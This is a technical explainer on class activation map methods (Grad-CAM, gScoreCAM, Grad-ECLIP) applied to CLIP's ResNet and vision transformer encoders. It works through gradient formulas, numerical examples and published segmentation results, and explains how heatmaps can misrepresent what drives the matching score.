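# Grad-CAM, gScoreCAM and Grad-ECLIP: class activation maps for CLIP's image-text similarity

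## Background: CLIP's matching score and class activation maps

CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training) is a neural network that OpenAI released in 2021. It measures how well an image matches a piece of text. Given a photograph and the words "a dog on a beach", it returns one number, which is higher for a better match. Developers use it to sort images into categories named in plain words and to search picture collections. The number does not show which part of the image produced it.

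Class activation maps show which parts of an image contribute to a model's score. Each map is a heatmap, a coarse grid of importance values that software enlarges to the size of the image and usually lays over it in color. The earliest of these methods predate CLIP. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, proposed the best-known one for image classifiers and captioning systems, and published the conference version in 2017. In 2022 Chen, Li and colleagues, in *gScoreCAM*, adapted ScoreCAM, a slower method, to CLIP. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Grad-ECLIP*, extended a method designed for CLIP that they had first presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2024.

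### The matching score

CLIP has two separate networks. The image encoder turns a picture into a list of numbers, called its embedding, and the text encoder turns a caption into a list of the same length. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained both from scratch on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. At each step they compared every image with every text in a batch of 32,768 pairs, and adjusted the encoders so that similarity rose for the true pairs and fell for the roughly one billion false ones. The model only had to learn which caption as a whole belonged to which image, and the training data had no labels marking where objects were in the pictures.

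The measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two embeddings. With $F_I$ for the image embedding and $F_T$ for the text embedding, the matching score is

$$S(I,T) = \cos(F_I, F_T) = \frac{F_I \cdot F_T}{\lVert F_I \rVert \, \lVert F_T \rVert}$$

The matching score lies between −1 and 1 and depends on the directions of the two vectors, not their lengths. To classify an image, a user embeds a text for each candidate category and picks the category whose text has the highest score. A heatmap made from the matching score for "boat" therefore concerns that score, not the difference between the scores for "boat" and "ship".

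The two encoders exchange no information before this final comparison. Some other vision-language models have cross-attention layers, which mix image and text features. CLIP has none, and Chen and colleagues point out the practical reason, which is that separate encoders let a search engine compute its embeddings once and store them. Because the encoders are separate, an image's features inside the image encoder are the same whatever the text is, so any difference between its heatmaps for "dog" and "ball" has to come from how the method weights those features.

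### Attention

Both versions of CLIP's image encoder rely on attention, an operation that merges many feature vectors into one by a weighted sum. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, gave it the form that is now standard. Suppose there is one feature vector per image location. The layer multiplies these vectors by learned matrices to obtain a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$ for each location $i$, and obtains a query $q$ in the same way from the vector whose output it is computing. It then takes the dot product of the query with every key and divides by the square root of the key length $d$. Next comes the softmax, which exponentiates each result and divides by the total, so that the weights are positive and sum to one. The output is

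$$o = \sum_i a_i v_i, \qquad a_i = \frac{\exp(q \cdot k_i / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_j \exp(q \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})}$$

A location's key thus affects its weight, and its value determines what it contributes. Because softmax exponentiates the scaled dot products, a location whose scaled dot product is 3 higher than another's gets about twenty times the weight. Softmax attention can therefore put nearly all its weight on a few locations.

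A layer runs several such operations, called attention heads, in parallel. Each head has its own, smaller queries, keys and values, and so its own attention weights. The layer concatenates the heads' outputs and multiplies the result by another learned matrix.

### The two kinds of image encoder

Radford and colleagues trained eight versions of CLIP, five with a ResNet as image encoder and three with a vision transformer (ViT). *Adapting CLIP For Phrase Localization Without Further Training* (2022) describes the ResNet as having many convolution layers followed by one attention layer, and the ViT as having one convolution layer followed by several attention layers.

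A ResNet applies small learned filters in successive layers to turn an image into a coarse grid with a long feature vector at each location. The final grid has 12 × 12 locations with 3,072 features each in the RN50x16 version, and 9 × 9 locations with 2,560 features each in RN50x4. A channel consists of one feature's values at all locations, so it can be viewed as a small grayscale image of where that feature is strong. Class activation maps are built from these channels.

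The encoder must then reduce the grid to a single vector. An ordinary ResNet does this with global average pooling, which averages each channel over all locations. CLIP's ResNet uses attention pooling instead. According to *DenseCLIP* (2021), the encoder first computes the average, joins it to the grid as one extra vector, and feeds the whole sequence to a multi-head attention layer. *Extract Free Dense Labels from CLIP* (2021) describes the average as supplying the query and each location as supplying a key and a value. The output for that query, after a linear projection, is the image embedding. A small object in one corner can therefore dominate the embedding if its key fits the query well, whereas plain averaging would dilute it among 144 cells.

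*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the vision transformer. The model cuts the image into square patches, turns each patch into a vector with a linear map, and adds a learned vector that encodes the patch's position. The resulting vectors are called patch tokens. The model places one more learned vector, the class token (CLS), in front of them, and this token starts out identical for every image. Each layer updates every token in two steps, first with attention over all the tokens and then with a small network that processes each token separately. Each step adds its result to the token's current value. The "Base" size has 12 layers, 768 features per token and 12 attention heads. The number after the slash in a name such as ViT-B/32 is the side of a patch in pixels, so a 224 × 224 image yields a 7 × 7 grid of patch tokens in ViT-B/32 and a 14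 × 14 grid in ViT-B/16.

After the last layer, CLIP keeps only the class token and projects it linearly to obtain $F_I$. Zhao and colleagues stress that the final patch tokens are not used in the matching score, so the score's gradient with respect to them is zero. Information from the patches must reach the class token earlier, through the keys and values of the attention layers.

### The original class activation map

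Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, found that some image classifiers contain a heatmap almost for free. The network has to end in a particular way: a last convolutional layer, then global average pooling, then a linear classifier. Write $A_i^k$ for the value of channel $k$ at location $i$, $Z$ for the number of locations, and $w_k^c$ for the classifier's weight from channel $k$ to class $c$. Leaving out the constant bias term, the class score is a sum over channels of averages over locations, and the two sums can change places:

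$$y^c = \sum_k w_k^c \, \frac{1}{Z}\sum_i A_i^k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_i \underbrace{\sum_k w_k^c A_i^k}_{M_i^c}$$

The inner sum $M_i^c$ is the class activation map (CAM). Take a grid of four locations and two channels. The first channel has the values 4, 0, 0, 0 and the class weight 1; the second has the values 0, 2, 2, 0 and the class weight −0.5. Both channels average 1, so the score is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. The map is 4, −1, −1, 0, and its average is again 0.5. At the level of the grid, then, the map involves no approximation: it splits the score into one share per location. (Chen and colleagues print the formula with a softmax around the class weights. The original has none, and adding one would destroy this equality.)

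Class activation mapping works only with certain network architectures. To get maps from popular networks of the time, Zhou and colleagues removed the layers between the last convolutions and the output, inserted average pooling and retrained the networks, which in most cases lowered classification accuracy by one or two percentage points.

CLIP has neither of the two ingredients, as Chen and colleagues note for its ResNets. The missing classifier is the lesser problem, because for a fixed text the text embedding acts much like a row of classifier weights, as Radford and colleagues describe it. But these weights apply to the image embedding after attention pooling, not to the channels of the grid. The attention weights $a_i$ change with the image, and the cosine divides by the length of the embedding. No fixed set of channel weights therefore turns the grid into the matching score, so the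 sums cannot be exchanged. In the ViT, the final patch tokens are not pooled at all.

### Grad-CAM

Selvaraju and colleagues removed the architectural restriction by reading the channel weights off the gradient instead of the classifier. The user picks a target layer, the layer whose features will make up the heatmap, and a score $y$. One backward pass through the network yields the derivative of $y$ with respect to every feature in that layer, that is, the rate at which the score would change if the feature grew slightly. Averaging these derivatives over all locations gives one weight per channel:

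$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_i \frac{\partial y}{\partial A_i^k}$$

The heatmap is the weighted sum of the channels, with negative values set to zero by the function ReLU:

$$H_i = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k A_i^k\Big)$$

The ReLU keeps only locations with a positive influence on the class score, since those with a negative influence probably belong to something else in the picture. Selvaraju and colleagues observed that without the ReLU, the maps sometimes highlighted more than the named class and located objects less well.

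On a network that meets CAM's requirements, the derivative of the score with respect to $A_i^k$ is $w_k^c/Z$ at every location. Grad-CAM's channel weights therefore equal the classifier's weights up to a constant factor, which disappears when software rescales the map for display. In the example above, the channel weights are 0.25 and −0.125, and the map is 1, 0, 0, 0. In this sense, Grad-CAM generalizes CAM. It also works for any score that has a derivative, including the probability of a caption or of an answer to a question about an image, and CLIP's cosine similarity.

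Outside that special case, the method is an approximation, and averaging the derivatives over locations can lose information. With attention pooling, a channel's derivative generally differs from one location to the next. If raising the channel's value at the dog would increase the score and raising it at the sofa would lower the score by the same amount, the two effects cancel and the channel gets a weight of zero, although the score depends on it in both places.

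As Wall, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers*, the formula also assumes that the target layer has a grid with height and width, and channels that each carry a meaningful visual pattern. In a ResNet, the last convolutional layer is the natural candidate. In a ViT, the target could be the patch tokens, attention weights, attention outputs or one of several other intermediate results, and each choice changes what the heatmap means. The patch tokens can be rearranged into a grid, but by then attention has mixed information from the whole image into every token.

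### Localization and faithfulness

People judge heatmaps by localization and faithfulness, which are easy to confuse. Localization is how well the highlighted area matches the object named in the text. Faithfulness is how well the heatmap reflects what the model's score depends on. The two agree when the model bases its score on the object, which it does not always do.

In *Analyzing Classifiers*, Bach, Montavon and colleagues (2015) compared a neural network with an older kind of classifier, based on Fisher vectors (statistics of many small image regions), on a standard set of photographs. The two performed fairly similarly on the class "boat", with an average precision of 77 percent for the network and 71 percent for the Fisher vectors. The paper made heatmaps for both with a technique that passes the score backward through the model and divides it among the pixels. The network's heat lay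 on the boat, while the other classifier's lay mostly on the water below it.

The second heatmap fails at localization, but it may well describe the classifier correctly. We can check this by altering the highlighted region and seeing whether the score drops. When Bach and colleagues replaced image regions with noise, the Fisher-vector scores fell faster if they started with the hottest regions than if they went in random order. The same classifier's heatmaps for "horse" highlighted a small source tag in the corner of the photograph. About a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019), Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues pasted one onto a picture of a Ferrari, and the prediction changed from "car" to "horse".

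CLIP can rely on the same kind of shortcut, though it is harder to say how often it does. Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025), in *Concept Regions Matter*, show an image that CLIP correctly labels "water ouzel", a bird of fast streams, while their heatmap highlights the surrounding water. They made the map by hiding groups of similar patches from the encoder and measuring how far the matching score fell. Across the standard test set ImageNet, they attributed only 9.1 percent of CLIP's errors to the background, but that figure excludes correct answers reached for the wrong reason, such as the water ouzel. In a separate test, they used an image editor to place objects from 33 classes in new surroundings. Accuracy fell by about 24 percentage points on average, by more than 50 for some classes and hardly at all for others, though flaws in the edited images may explain some of the loss. In the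 water ouzel image, a heatmap that highlighted only the bird would be rated perfect for localization but would misrepresent which part of the image produced the matching score.

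## Grad-CAM with the image-text score as target, on CLIP's ResNet encoders

Grad-CAM works with any differentiable score, so CLIP's image-text matching score can replace the class score of an ordinary classifier. *CLIPCAM* (Hsia, Lin and colleagues, 2022) was an early example, presenting the combination as a simple baseline for locating objects and actions named in a text without extra training. It tested the method on two photo datasets, Open Images and HICO-DET. The published code can also mask the areas with the highest heatmap values and rerun the method several times to show weaker areas.

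Others have used the maps as a quick check before further experiments. *Exploiting CLIP-based Multi-modal Approach for Artwork Classification and Retrieval* (2023) shows four of them, made from the last convolutional layer with artwork descriptions as texts. The maps looked sensible enough to make the researchers confident that CLIP would suit the domain. The conclusions such a map can support depend on the details of the gradient, which differ in several ways from the classifier case.

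### The gradient of the matching score

By the chain rule, the derivative of the score with respect to a feature in the grid is the derivative of the score with respect to the image embedding, multiplied by the derivative of the embedding with respect to that feature. The text affects Grad-CAM only through the first of these two factors.

Write $u$ for the image embedding divided by its length and $t$ for the text embedding divided by its length, so that $S = u \cdot t$. When $F_I$ changes, the dot product in the numerator of the cosine changes, which contributes $t / \lVert F_I \rVert$. The length in the denominator changes too, which contributes $-S u / \lVert F_I \rVert$. Together:

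$$\nabla S = \frac{\partial S}{\partial F_I} = \frac{t - S\,u}{\lVert F_I \rVert}$$

For an image embedding of (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1, and a text embedding of (1, 0), the matching score is their cosine similarity, 0.6. Its gradient with respect to the image embedding is (1, 0) − 0.6 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.64, −0.48). The gradient is negative in the second dimension, where the text embedding is zero, because increasing that dimension would turn the image embedding away from the text and lower the cosine. If the score were a plain dot product, the gradient would be the text embedding itself, (1, 0), which has no negative component.

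The gradient is always perpendicular to the image embedding, because changing only the embedding's length leaves the cosine unchanged. In this example, their dot product is 0.6 × 0.64 − 0.8 × 0.48 = 0. This helps explain why so many of Grad-CAM's channel weights are negative, as discussed below.

In training, CLIP multiplies the cosine by a learned factor, the inverse of the temperature. Radford and colleagues started this factor at about 14 and capped it at 100. After training it is constant. A copy of OpenAI's code in the documentation of Backprop, a software library, returns the cosine already multiplied by the factor, so a program that takes CLIP's raw output as its target computes the heatmap for a multiple of $S$. This doesn't change the final heatmap. A factor of 100 makes every derivative, channel weight and map value 100 times larger, ReLU preserves the proportions, and the usual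 rescaling of the map to a maximum of 1 removes the factor. The rescaling cancels the division by $\lVert F_I \rVert$ in the same way.

Rescaling also removes information about a map's overall strength. If a text has little to do with the picture, its map may be faint everywhere, but its hottest cell still becomes 1. Maps for different texts are commonly compared side by side. *Do VLMs Have Bad Eyes?* (2025), for example, compares Grad-CAM maps for several prompts on the same image to find out whether CLIP's failures to connect a color or shape with the right object show up in the maps. For "a green circle", the map did land on the green circle. Such comparisons show where each score is most sensitive, but the maps' brightness does not show which text fits better, so the matching scores have to be read alongside them.

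### One text or several

Instead of a single cosine, a user can take the probability that CLIP gives to one text out of a list. Write $\beta$ for the learned factor and $S_c$ for the matching score of text $c$. The probability is a softmax over the list, and its gradient contains the gradients of all the texts:

$$p_c = \frac{\exp(\beta S_c)}{\sum_j \exp(\beta S_j)}, \qquad \nabla p_c = \beta\, p_c \sum_{j \neq c} p_j \,(\nabla S_c - \nabla S_j)$$

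With only two texts, the gradient is $\beta p_1 p_2 (\nabla S_1 - \nabla S_2)$. The factor $\beta p_1 p_2$ is positive and the same for every channel, so rescaling removes it and leaves the first text's gradient minus the second's, however probable either text is. The later steps up to the ReLU are linear, so the channel weights are also the first text's minus the second's.

Suppose one cell of an image shows a boat and another shows water, and one channel responds to hulls and another to waves. The boat cell has values of 2 for hulls and 0 for waves, and the water cell has 0 and 3. For the text "boat", the channel weights are 0.5 and 0.3, since waves also make a caption about a boat more likely. For "water", they are 0.1 and 0.6. With the cosine for "boat" as target, the boat cell gets 0.5 × 2 = 1.0 and the water cell gets 0.3 × 3 = 0.9, so the map barely separates them. With the softmax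 over both texts, the channel weights are 0.4 and −0.3. The boat cell then gets 0.8, and the water cell gets −0.9, which ReLU sets to zero.

With three or more texts, the temperature affects the map because it determines how much weight each competitor gets. If two competitors have cosines of 0.25 and 0.20, the first gets about twice as much weight as the second when $\beta$ is 14, and about 150 times as much when $\beta$ is 100. When $\beta$ is 100, the map is in effect a comparison with the strongest competitor alone.

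Selvaraju and colleagues used the class score before the softmax as the target. In *CLIP is Also an Efficient Segmenter*, Lin, Chen and colleagues (2022) deliberately used the score after the softmax instead. Their method, CLIP-ES, turns heatmaps into object outlines for training segmentation networks, starting from photographs labelled only with the names of the objects present. With the pre-softmax score as target, the maps confused objects with one another, such as a person and a cow, and with their usual surroundings, such as a boat and water. This may seem odd, since CLIP's own training uses a softmax. Lin and colleagues suspect that because one caption can mention several things, training never forces "person" and "cow" to compete. They did not test that explanation, but they measured the softmax's effect.

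Lin and colleagues measured mean intersection over union, which is the area shared by the predicted and true outlines divided by the area they cover together, averaged over the classes. On the training images of PASCAL VOC 2012, which has 20 object classes, Grad-CAM reached 49.4 percent with the plain image-text score as target. Applying a softmax over the 20 class names raised this to 53.3 percent. Adding 25 names of common backgrounds, among them "water", "sea", "railway" and "railroad", raised it to 58.6 percent. The result for trains rose from 43.8 to 57.5 percent, and the result for boats rose by 22.8 points. The background names accounted for more than half of the total gain, but someone had to choose them with these classes in mind.

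The wording of the text also affected the maps. Maps for "person" tended to cover only faces. When Lin and colleagues changed the text to "person with clothes, people, human", the score for that class rose from 43.6 to 51.6 percent. They also found that averaging over many prompt templates, which helps CLIP classify images, was not the best choice for these maps. They explain that averaging makes the leading class more dominant, which in a softmax suppresses other classes even if they are in the picture. Of 20 templates they compared, those that spread the probability more evenly over the classes present generally gave better outlines. They adopted the template "a clean origami", followed by the class name.

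After two refinement steps, the outlines reached 75.0 percent, and a segmentation network trained on such outlines scored 73.8 percent on the validation images. *Frozen CLIP* (2024) later reported 76.4 percent on the same images.

The softmax ablation is limited evidence about ResNets, because Lin and colleagues ran it on the vision transformer ViT-B/16 and changed how that encoder forms its image embedding, so the score was not quite CLIP's own. With the smallest ResNet, RN50, their maps reached only 38.2 percent, against 43.8 percent for ViT-B/16 with its normal embedding. They found that the ResNet's maps often covered just the most distinctive part of an object. The subtraction works the same way in both encoders, but the gain on a ResNet may well differ in size.

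The softmax map is also less faithful to the matching score. In the boat example, the waves channel raises the matching score for "boat", with a weight of 0.3, but the softmax map leaves the water out because waves raise the score for "water" even more. The map correctly explains why CLIP prefers "boat" to "water", but it is misleading about why the matching score for "boat" is high. The cosine is therefore better for finding shortcuts, such as the water around the water ouzel, and the softmax is better for outlining the boat.

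### From the score to the heatmap

Chen and colleagues use the output of the last ReLU in the ResNet's final group of layers (layer4 in the code) as the target layer. This is the encoder's last spatial grid, because attention pooling follows directly. In RN50x16, the grid has 12 × 12 locations for an input of 384 × 384 pixels. Each location corresponds to a square of 32 × 32 pixels, although its features also depend on a wider area around that square. The ReLU ensures that no feature value in the layer is negative.

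The program then follows Grad-CAM's usual steps. In RN50x16, the backward pass through attention pooling yields 442,368 derivatives, one for every value in the target layer. The program averages the 144 derivatives of each channel to get 3,072 channel weights. The weighted sum of the channels, followed by the ReLU, gives a single grid of 144 values. The program enlarges this grid by interpolation, which produces the smooth contours in the final picture.

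A map takes one forward and one backward pass, which Chen and colleagues measured at about a fifth of a second on an older graphics card. For another text with the same image, only the text embedding and the steps after it need to be recomputed.

### What averaging does to attention pooling

Averaging the derivatives discards most of what attention pooling contributes. To see why, we need attention pooling as a formula. Bu and Gandelsman (2025), in *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition*, write the image embedding as a sum over attention heads $h$ and over the vectors that enter the layer:

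$$F_I = \sum_h \sum_{i=0}^{Z} a_i^h \, x_i \, W^h$$

Here $x_1$ to $x_Z$ are the feature vectors of the $Z$ locations and $x_0$ is their average, each with a learned position vector added. The matrix $W^h$ combines the head's value matrix with its part of the output projection. The weights $a_i^h$ are the attention weights, and within each head they sum to one. (The formula leaves out constant bias terms, which do not affect derivatives along the path considered here.)

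A feature in the grid can influence the embedding through the values, the keys and the query. Take the values first, with the attention weights held fixed. Raising channel $k$ at location $i$ changes $x_i$ directly, and it changes the average $x_0$ by a $Z$-th as much. If $g_k^h$ stands for the dot product of row $k$ of $W^h$ with $\nabla S$, the derivative is

$$\frac{\partial S}{\partial A_i^k} = \sum_h \Big(a_i^h + \frac{a_0^h}{Z}\Big)\, g_k^h$$

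At this point the derivative still depends on where each head attended. Averaging over the locations adds up all the attention weights of a head, and the sum is one:

$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_h g_k^h \Big(\sum_{i=1}^{Z} a_i^h + a_0^h\Big) = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_h g_k^h$$

Suppose that, for a single head and a grid of four locations, the attention weight is 0.2 on the average and 0.5, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 on the locations. The factors in front of $g_k$ are then 0.55, 0.15, 0.15 and 0.15, with a mean of 0.25. The mean would still be 0.25 if the weight of 0.5 were on the last location instead.

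The keys add nothing to the channel weight either. Averaging a channel's derivatives is equivalent, up to a constant, to raising the channel by the same tiny amount at every location and measuring the change in the score. This adds the same vector to every key, so for a fixed query, the dot products with the keys all shift by the same amount and softmax returns the same attention weights. But the encoder computes the query from the average of the grid, so the query shifts too, and the new query may match some keys better than others. The attention pattern affects Grad-CAM's channel weights only through this change in the query. Because each weight applies to a whole channel, two locations with the same features still get the same heat.

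Suppose a photograph shows two dogs whose cells have identical features, and attention pooling puts 90 percent of its weight on the left dog and almost none on the right one. Grad-CAM's map gives both dogs the same heat, even though the matching score depends far more on the left one. On a ResNet encoder, a Grad-CAM map would therefore not literally show the model's visual attention, although this is a common description and *Do VLMs Have Bad Eyes?* uses it for its maps.

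Discarding the attention weights has one advantage. Bu and Gandelsman found that the pooling layer in CLIP's ResNets always attends very strongly to the last location in the sequence, the bottom right corner of the grid. A map that multiplied each location by its attention weight would risk highlighting that corner in every image. Language models and vision transformers have similar "attention sinks", positions that receive a lot of attention for reasons that may be unrelated to their content.

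### Negative channel weights

Once averaging has removed the spatial information, a Grad-CAM map depends entirely on its channel weights. Chen and colleagues report that about 47 percent of these weights are negative on CLIP. They also averaged Grad-CAM's maps over 4,000 random samples and found that the result was negative everywhere. This must refer to the maps before the final ReLU, which would have removed any negative values. Since the features are never negative, the negative values must come from the weights.

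Individual maps can contain positive values even when the average map is negative everywhere, because a cell can be positive in the few pictures where the object lies there and strongly negative in all the others. Chen and colleagues found the negative average while investigating why Grad-CAM's maps looked less noisy than those of other methods. The result suggests that they looked cleaner because ReLU had removed much of their content.

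The cosine itself accounts for at least some of the negative weights. In a simplified attention pooling with one head and no position vectors or biases, the image embedding is a sum of the locations' contributions, weighted by attention. The cosine's gradient with respect to the embedding is perpendicular to the embedding, so its dot products with these contributions, weighted the same way, add up to zero. Apart from what comes through the query, these dot products are the map before ReLU, up to a constant factor. With features that are never negative, the sum can be zero only if some channel weights are negative or all active channels have zero weight.

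The same balance can lower the whole map. Suppose the dog's cell receives 0.7 of the attention and three background cells receive 0.1 each. If the dog's cell has a heat of 0.3, the background cells could have −0.7 each, because 0.7 × 0.3 equals 3 × 0.1 × 0.7. The plain average of the four cells is −0.45. If dogs appear equally often in each cell, the average map over many such pictures is −0.45 everywhere, even though the dog's cell is positive in every picture. The balance doesn't hold exactly in the real encoder, which has multiple heads (48 in RN50x16), biases and position vectors, so this can be only part of the explanation.

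In that example ReLU does what it should: it keeps the dog and removes the background. It can also do the opposite. Take four cells, the first with a dog and the second with a sofa, and two channels:

| | Dog | Sofa | Wall | Floor | Channel weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Channel 1 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Channel 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Weighted sum | −1 | 0.5 | −1 | 0 | |
| After ReLU | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | |

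Channel 1 supports the text "dog" and is by far the strongest at the dog. But channel 2 is also strong there, and its negative weight outweighs channel 1's support. After rescaling, the heatmap is 1 at the sofa and 0 at the dog.

The averaging may itself produce the negative weight. The derivative for channel 2 could be 2 at the dog and −2 in each of the other cells, because different heads attend to different places and some can raise the score while others lower it. The average would then be −1, as in the table, even though raising channel 2 at the dog would increase the score. If we multiplied each feature by its own derivative instead of by the average, the dog's cell would be 0.5 × 4 + 2 × 3 = 8, the highest value in the grid.

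Maps that favor the background are not limited to Grad-CAM on CLIP's ResNets. In *Exploring Visual Explanations for Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2022) made maps without gradients by comparing the final features at each location with the text embedding. They then subtracted the mean heat on the background from the mean heat on the named object, on a scale from −100 to 100 percent. Averaged over three datasets, the difference was −23.9 percent for ResNet-50 and −21.7 percent for ResNet-101, so the object typically received less heat than the background. Grad-CAM also gave inverted maps, though they tried it only on vision transformers. They attribute the inversion to pooling methods that resemble an average, which they think let object features end up at background locations and background features at object locations. To test this, they kept CLIP's encoders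 frozen and trained new projection layers with different kinds of pooling. The difference stayed negative with attention pooling, at −13.9 percent, but rose to 16.7 percent with max pooling, which keeps only the highest value of each feature. If they are right, some of the inversion is already in the features, and changing Grad-CAM's target or averaging would not fully remove it.

An obvious remedy is to ignore negative derivatives, as *Grad-CAM++* (2017) does for ordinary classifiers. It computes each channel weight from the positive derivatives only, and a version that also used the negative ones performed worse than Grad-CAM itself. In Chen and colleagues' tests on CLIP's RN50x16, Grad-CAM++ located objects better than Grad-CAM on ImageNet-v2, where most pictures show one central object, but worse on COCO, whose scenes usually contain several. Positive weights keep ReLU from erasing the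 object, but they do not ensure that the channels with the largest weights respond to it.

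## Grad-CAM on CLIP's vision transformer encoders

In CLIP's ResNets, Grad-CAM can use the last grid before attention pooling, because every location in that grid influences the matching score. In CLIP's vision transformers, Grad-CAM fails on the output of the last layer, where the patch tokens also form a grid (7 × 7, or 49 tokens, in ViT-B/32). CLIP computes the image embedding from the class token alone, so the score's gradient with respect to those patch tokens is zero.

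### Zero gradients in the last block

Papers and code often call a transformer layer a block. Write $x_i$ for token $i$ as it enters the last block. The block begins with layer normalization, which subtracts the mean of the token's features, divides by their standard deviation, and then scales and shifts each channel by learned amounts. Attention over all the normalized tokens follows, then a second normalization and the small network (MLP, for multilayer perceptron) that processes each token separately:

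$$r_i = x_i + \mathrm{Attn}_i\big(\mathrm{LN}_1(x)\big), \qquad z_i = r_i + \mathrm{MLP}\big(\mathrm{LN}_2(r_i)\big)$$

CLIP keeps only $z_{cls}$. The second step processes each token separately, so $z_{cls}$ depends only on $r_{cls}$ and not on any other $r_i$. A patch token can therefore affect the class token only through the attention in the first step, where $\mathrm{LN}_1(x_i)$ supplies its key and value. Changing a patch token after this attention does not affect the score.

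If the target layer is the block's output, each channel weight is the average of 49 zero gradients, so the map is blank even after rescaling. Wall and colleagues saw similar, nearly blank maps in the final layer of an ordinary ViT classifier, which also predicts from the class token alone.

The failure can also go unnoticed if a program averages the gradients over all 50 tokens instead of the 49 patches. The average is then the class token's gradient divided by 50, and the program produces a map. This map shows how well each patch token's features match the direction in which the class token would have to move to raise the score. But changing any of these patch tokens would not change the score, so a bright cell is not evidence that the score depends on that token.

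### Two usable target layers

The usual fixes take features from just before the last attention operation. Chen and colleagues use the output of the second-to-last block, $x_i$ in the notation above. Others use $\mathrm{LN}_1(x_i)$, the output of the first normalization inside the last block. According to Wall and colleagues, the output of a block's first normalization is one of the most common choices, and the library pytorch-grad-cam uses it.

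Papers do not always make clear whether they use the tokens before or after normalization. Lin and colleagues took the feature map before the last self-attention layer, and *Foundation Model Assisted Weakly Supervised Semantic Segmentation* (2023), which builds on their method, describes it in nearly the same words. That description fits both sets of tokens.

Lin and colleagues also computed the score from the average of the final patch tokens instead of the class token, so that every patch token affects the score directly. This raised their maps' overlap with the true outlines from 43.8 to 58.6 percent. They suppose that the class token concentrates on the patches that contribute most to it, whereas an average treats all patches equally and so covers more of each object.

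However, the map explains a different score from CLIP's own. CLIP's training never compared the final patch tokens with a text, and Cheng et al. (2025) describe the corresponding tokens in ViT classifiers as untrained. The weights that produce the patch tokens were trained, because the class token also passes through them. That may be why the average works as well as it does.

### The calculation for ViT-B/32

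In Chen and colleagues' method, the program first runs a forward pass and records the output of the 11th of the 12 blocks. This output has the shape 50 × 1 × 768, for 50 tokens, one image and 768 features. The program then computes the matching score for the chosen text and runs one backward pass to get the score's derivative with respect to each of the 38,400 recorded values.

Next, the program removes the class token from the features and the gradients, and reshapes the other 49 tokens into a 7 × 7 × 768 grid. The patches run row by row from the top left, so the ninth patch token becomes the second cell of the second row. Averaging each channel's gradients gives 768 channel weights, and the weighted sum and ReLU give 49 heat values, each for a square of 32 × 32 pixels. Chen and colleagues use the same grid to run gScoreCAM on this encoder.

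Token features leaving a transformer block can be positive or negative, unlike the features in the ResNet's target layer. A negative feature multiplied by a negative channel weight adds heat. A patch can therefore be hot because it has a strongly negative value in a channel that lowers the score, rather than because it contains anything that raises the score.

### Heat from other patches' gradients

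Layer normalization has an odd consequence for maps made from the second-last block's output. Doubling all the features of a patch token doubles their mean and their standard deviation as well, so the normalized token stays the same. Since the patch influences the score only through its normalized token, the doubling has no effect on the score either. The gradient at each patch must therefore be perpendicular to the patch's own features:

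$$x_i \cdot \frac{\partial S}{\partial x_i} = 0$$

(This ignores a tiny constant that software adds to avoid dividing by zero.) Grad-CAM multiplies the features of patch $i$ by the average of all $Z$ patches' gradients. The patch's own gradient drops out of this product:

$$\sum_k \alpha_k x_i^k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{j \neq i} x_i \cdot \frac{\partial S}{\partial x_j}$$

At this layer, then, all of a patch's heat comes from the gradients at other patches.

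This can greatly increase the heat of patches with long feature vectors. Suppose there are two patches with two features each, and simplify the normalization to a division by the vector's length. A dog patch has the features (3, 4) and the gradient (0.08, −0.06). A wall patch has the features (30, 0) and the gradient (0, 0.01). Each gradient is perpendicular to its patch's features. Averaging the gradients over the two patches gives channel weights of 0.04 and −0.025, so the dog's heat is 3 × 0.04 − 4 × 0.025 = 0.02, while the wall's is 30 × 0.04 = 1.2. The wall's heat is 60 times the dog's, although the score is less sensitive to the direction of the wall's features.

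Taking the features after normalization removes most of this effect. Normalization gives every token the same length (about 27.7 with 768 features) before the learned scaling and shifting, and a patch's own gradient contributes to its heat. As in the ResNets, averaging still discards most of the information about how each head divided its attention among the patches.

### The choices that remain

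Avoiding the zero gradients still leaves many possible maps. Wall and colleagues organize them in a taxonomy, which begins with six tensors in each block that could serve as the features. In a model that reads only the class token, four of the six have no patch gradients in the last block:

| Label | Features | Gradient at the patches in the last block |
|---|---|---|
| F1 | Tokens after the first normalization | Not zero |
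| F2 | Attention weights of each head | Not zero for attention from the class token |
| F3 | Output of each attention head | Zero |
| F4 | Tokens after the second normalization | Zero |
| F5 | Output of the MLP | Zero |
| F6 | Output of the whole block | Zero |

Grad-CAM also requires choosing a block. In earlier blocks, all six tensors can have useful gradients, and fewer attention layers have mixed information between patches.

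The channel weights can come from the patches or from the class token:

$$\tilde\alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i=1}^{Z} \frac{\partial S}{\partial A_i^k} \qquad \text{or} \qquad \hat\alpha_k = \frac{\partial S}{\partial A_{cls}^k}$$

The class-token version gives a visible map even at the last block's output, but it assumes that a channel has the same meaning in a patch token as in the class token. At that output, averaging over all 50 tokens produces the same map, since the two sets of weights differ only by a factor of 50.

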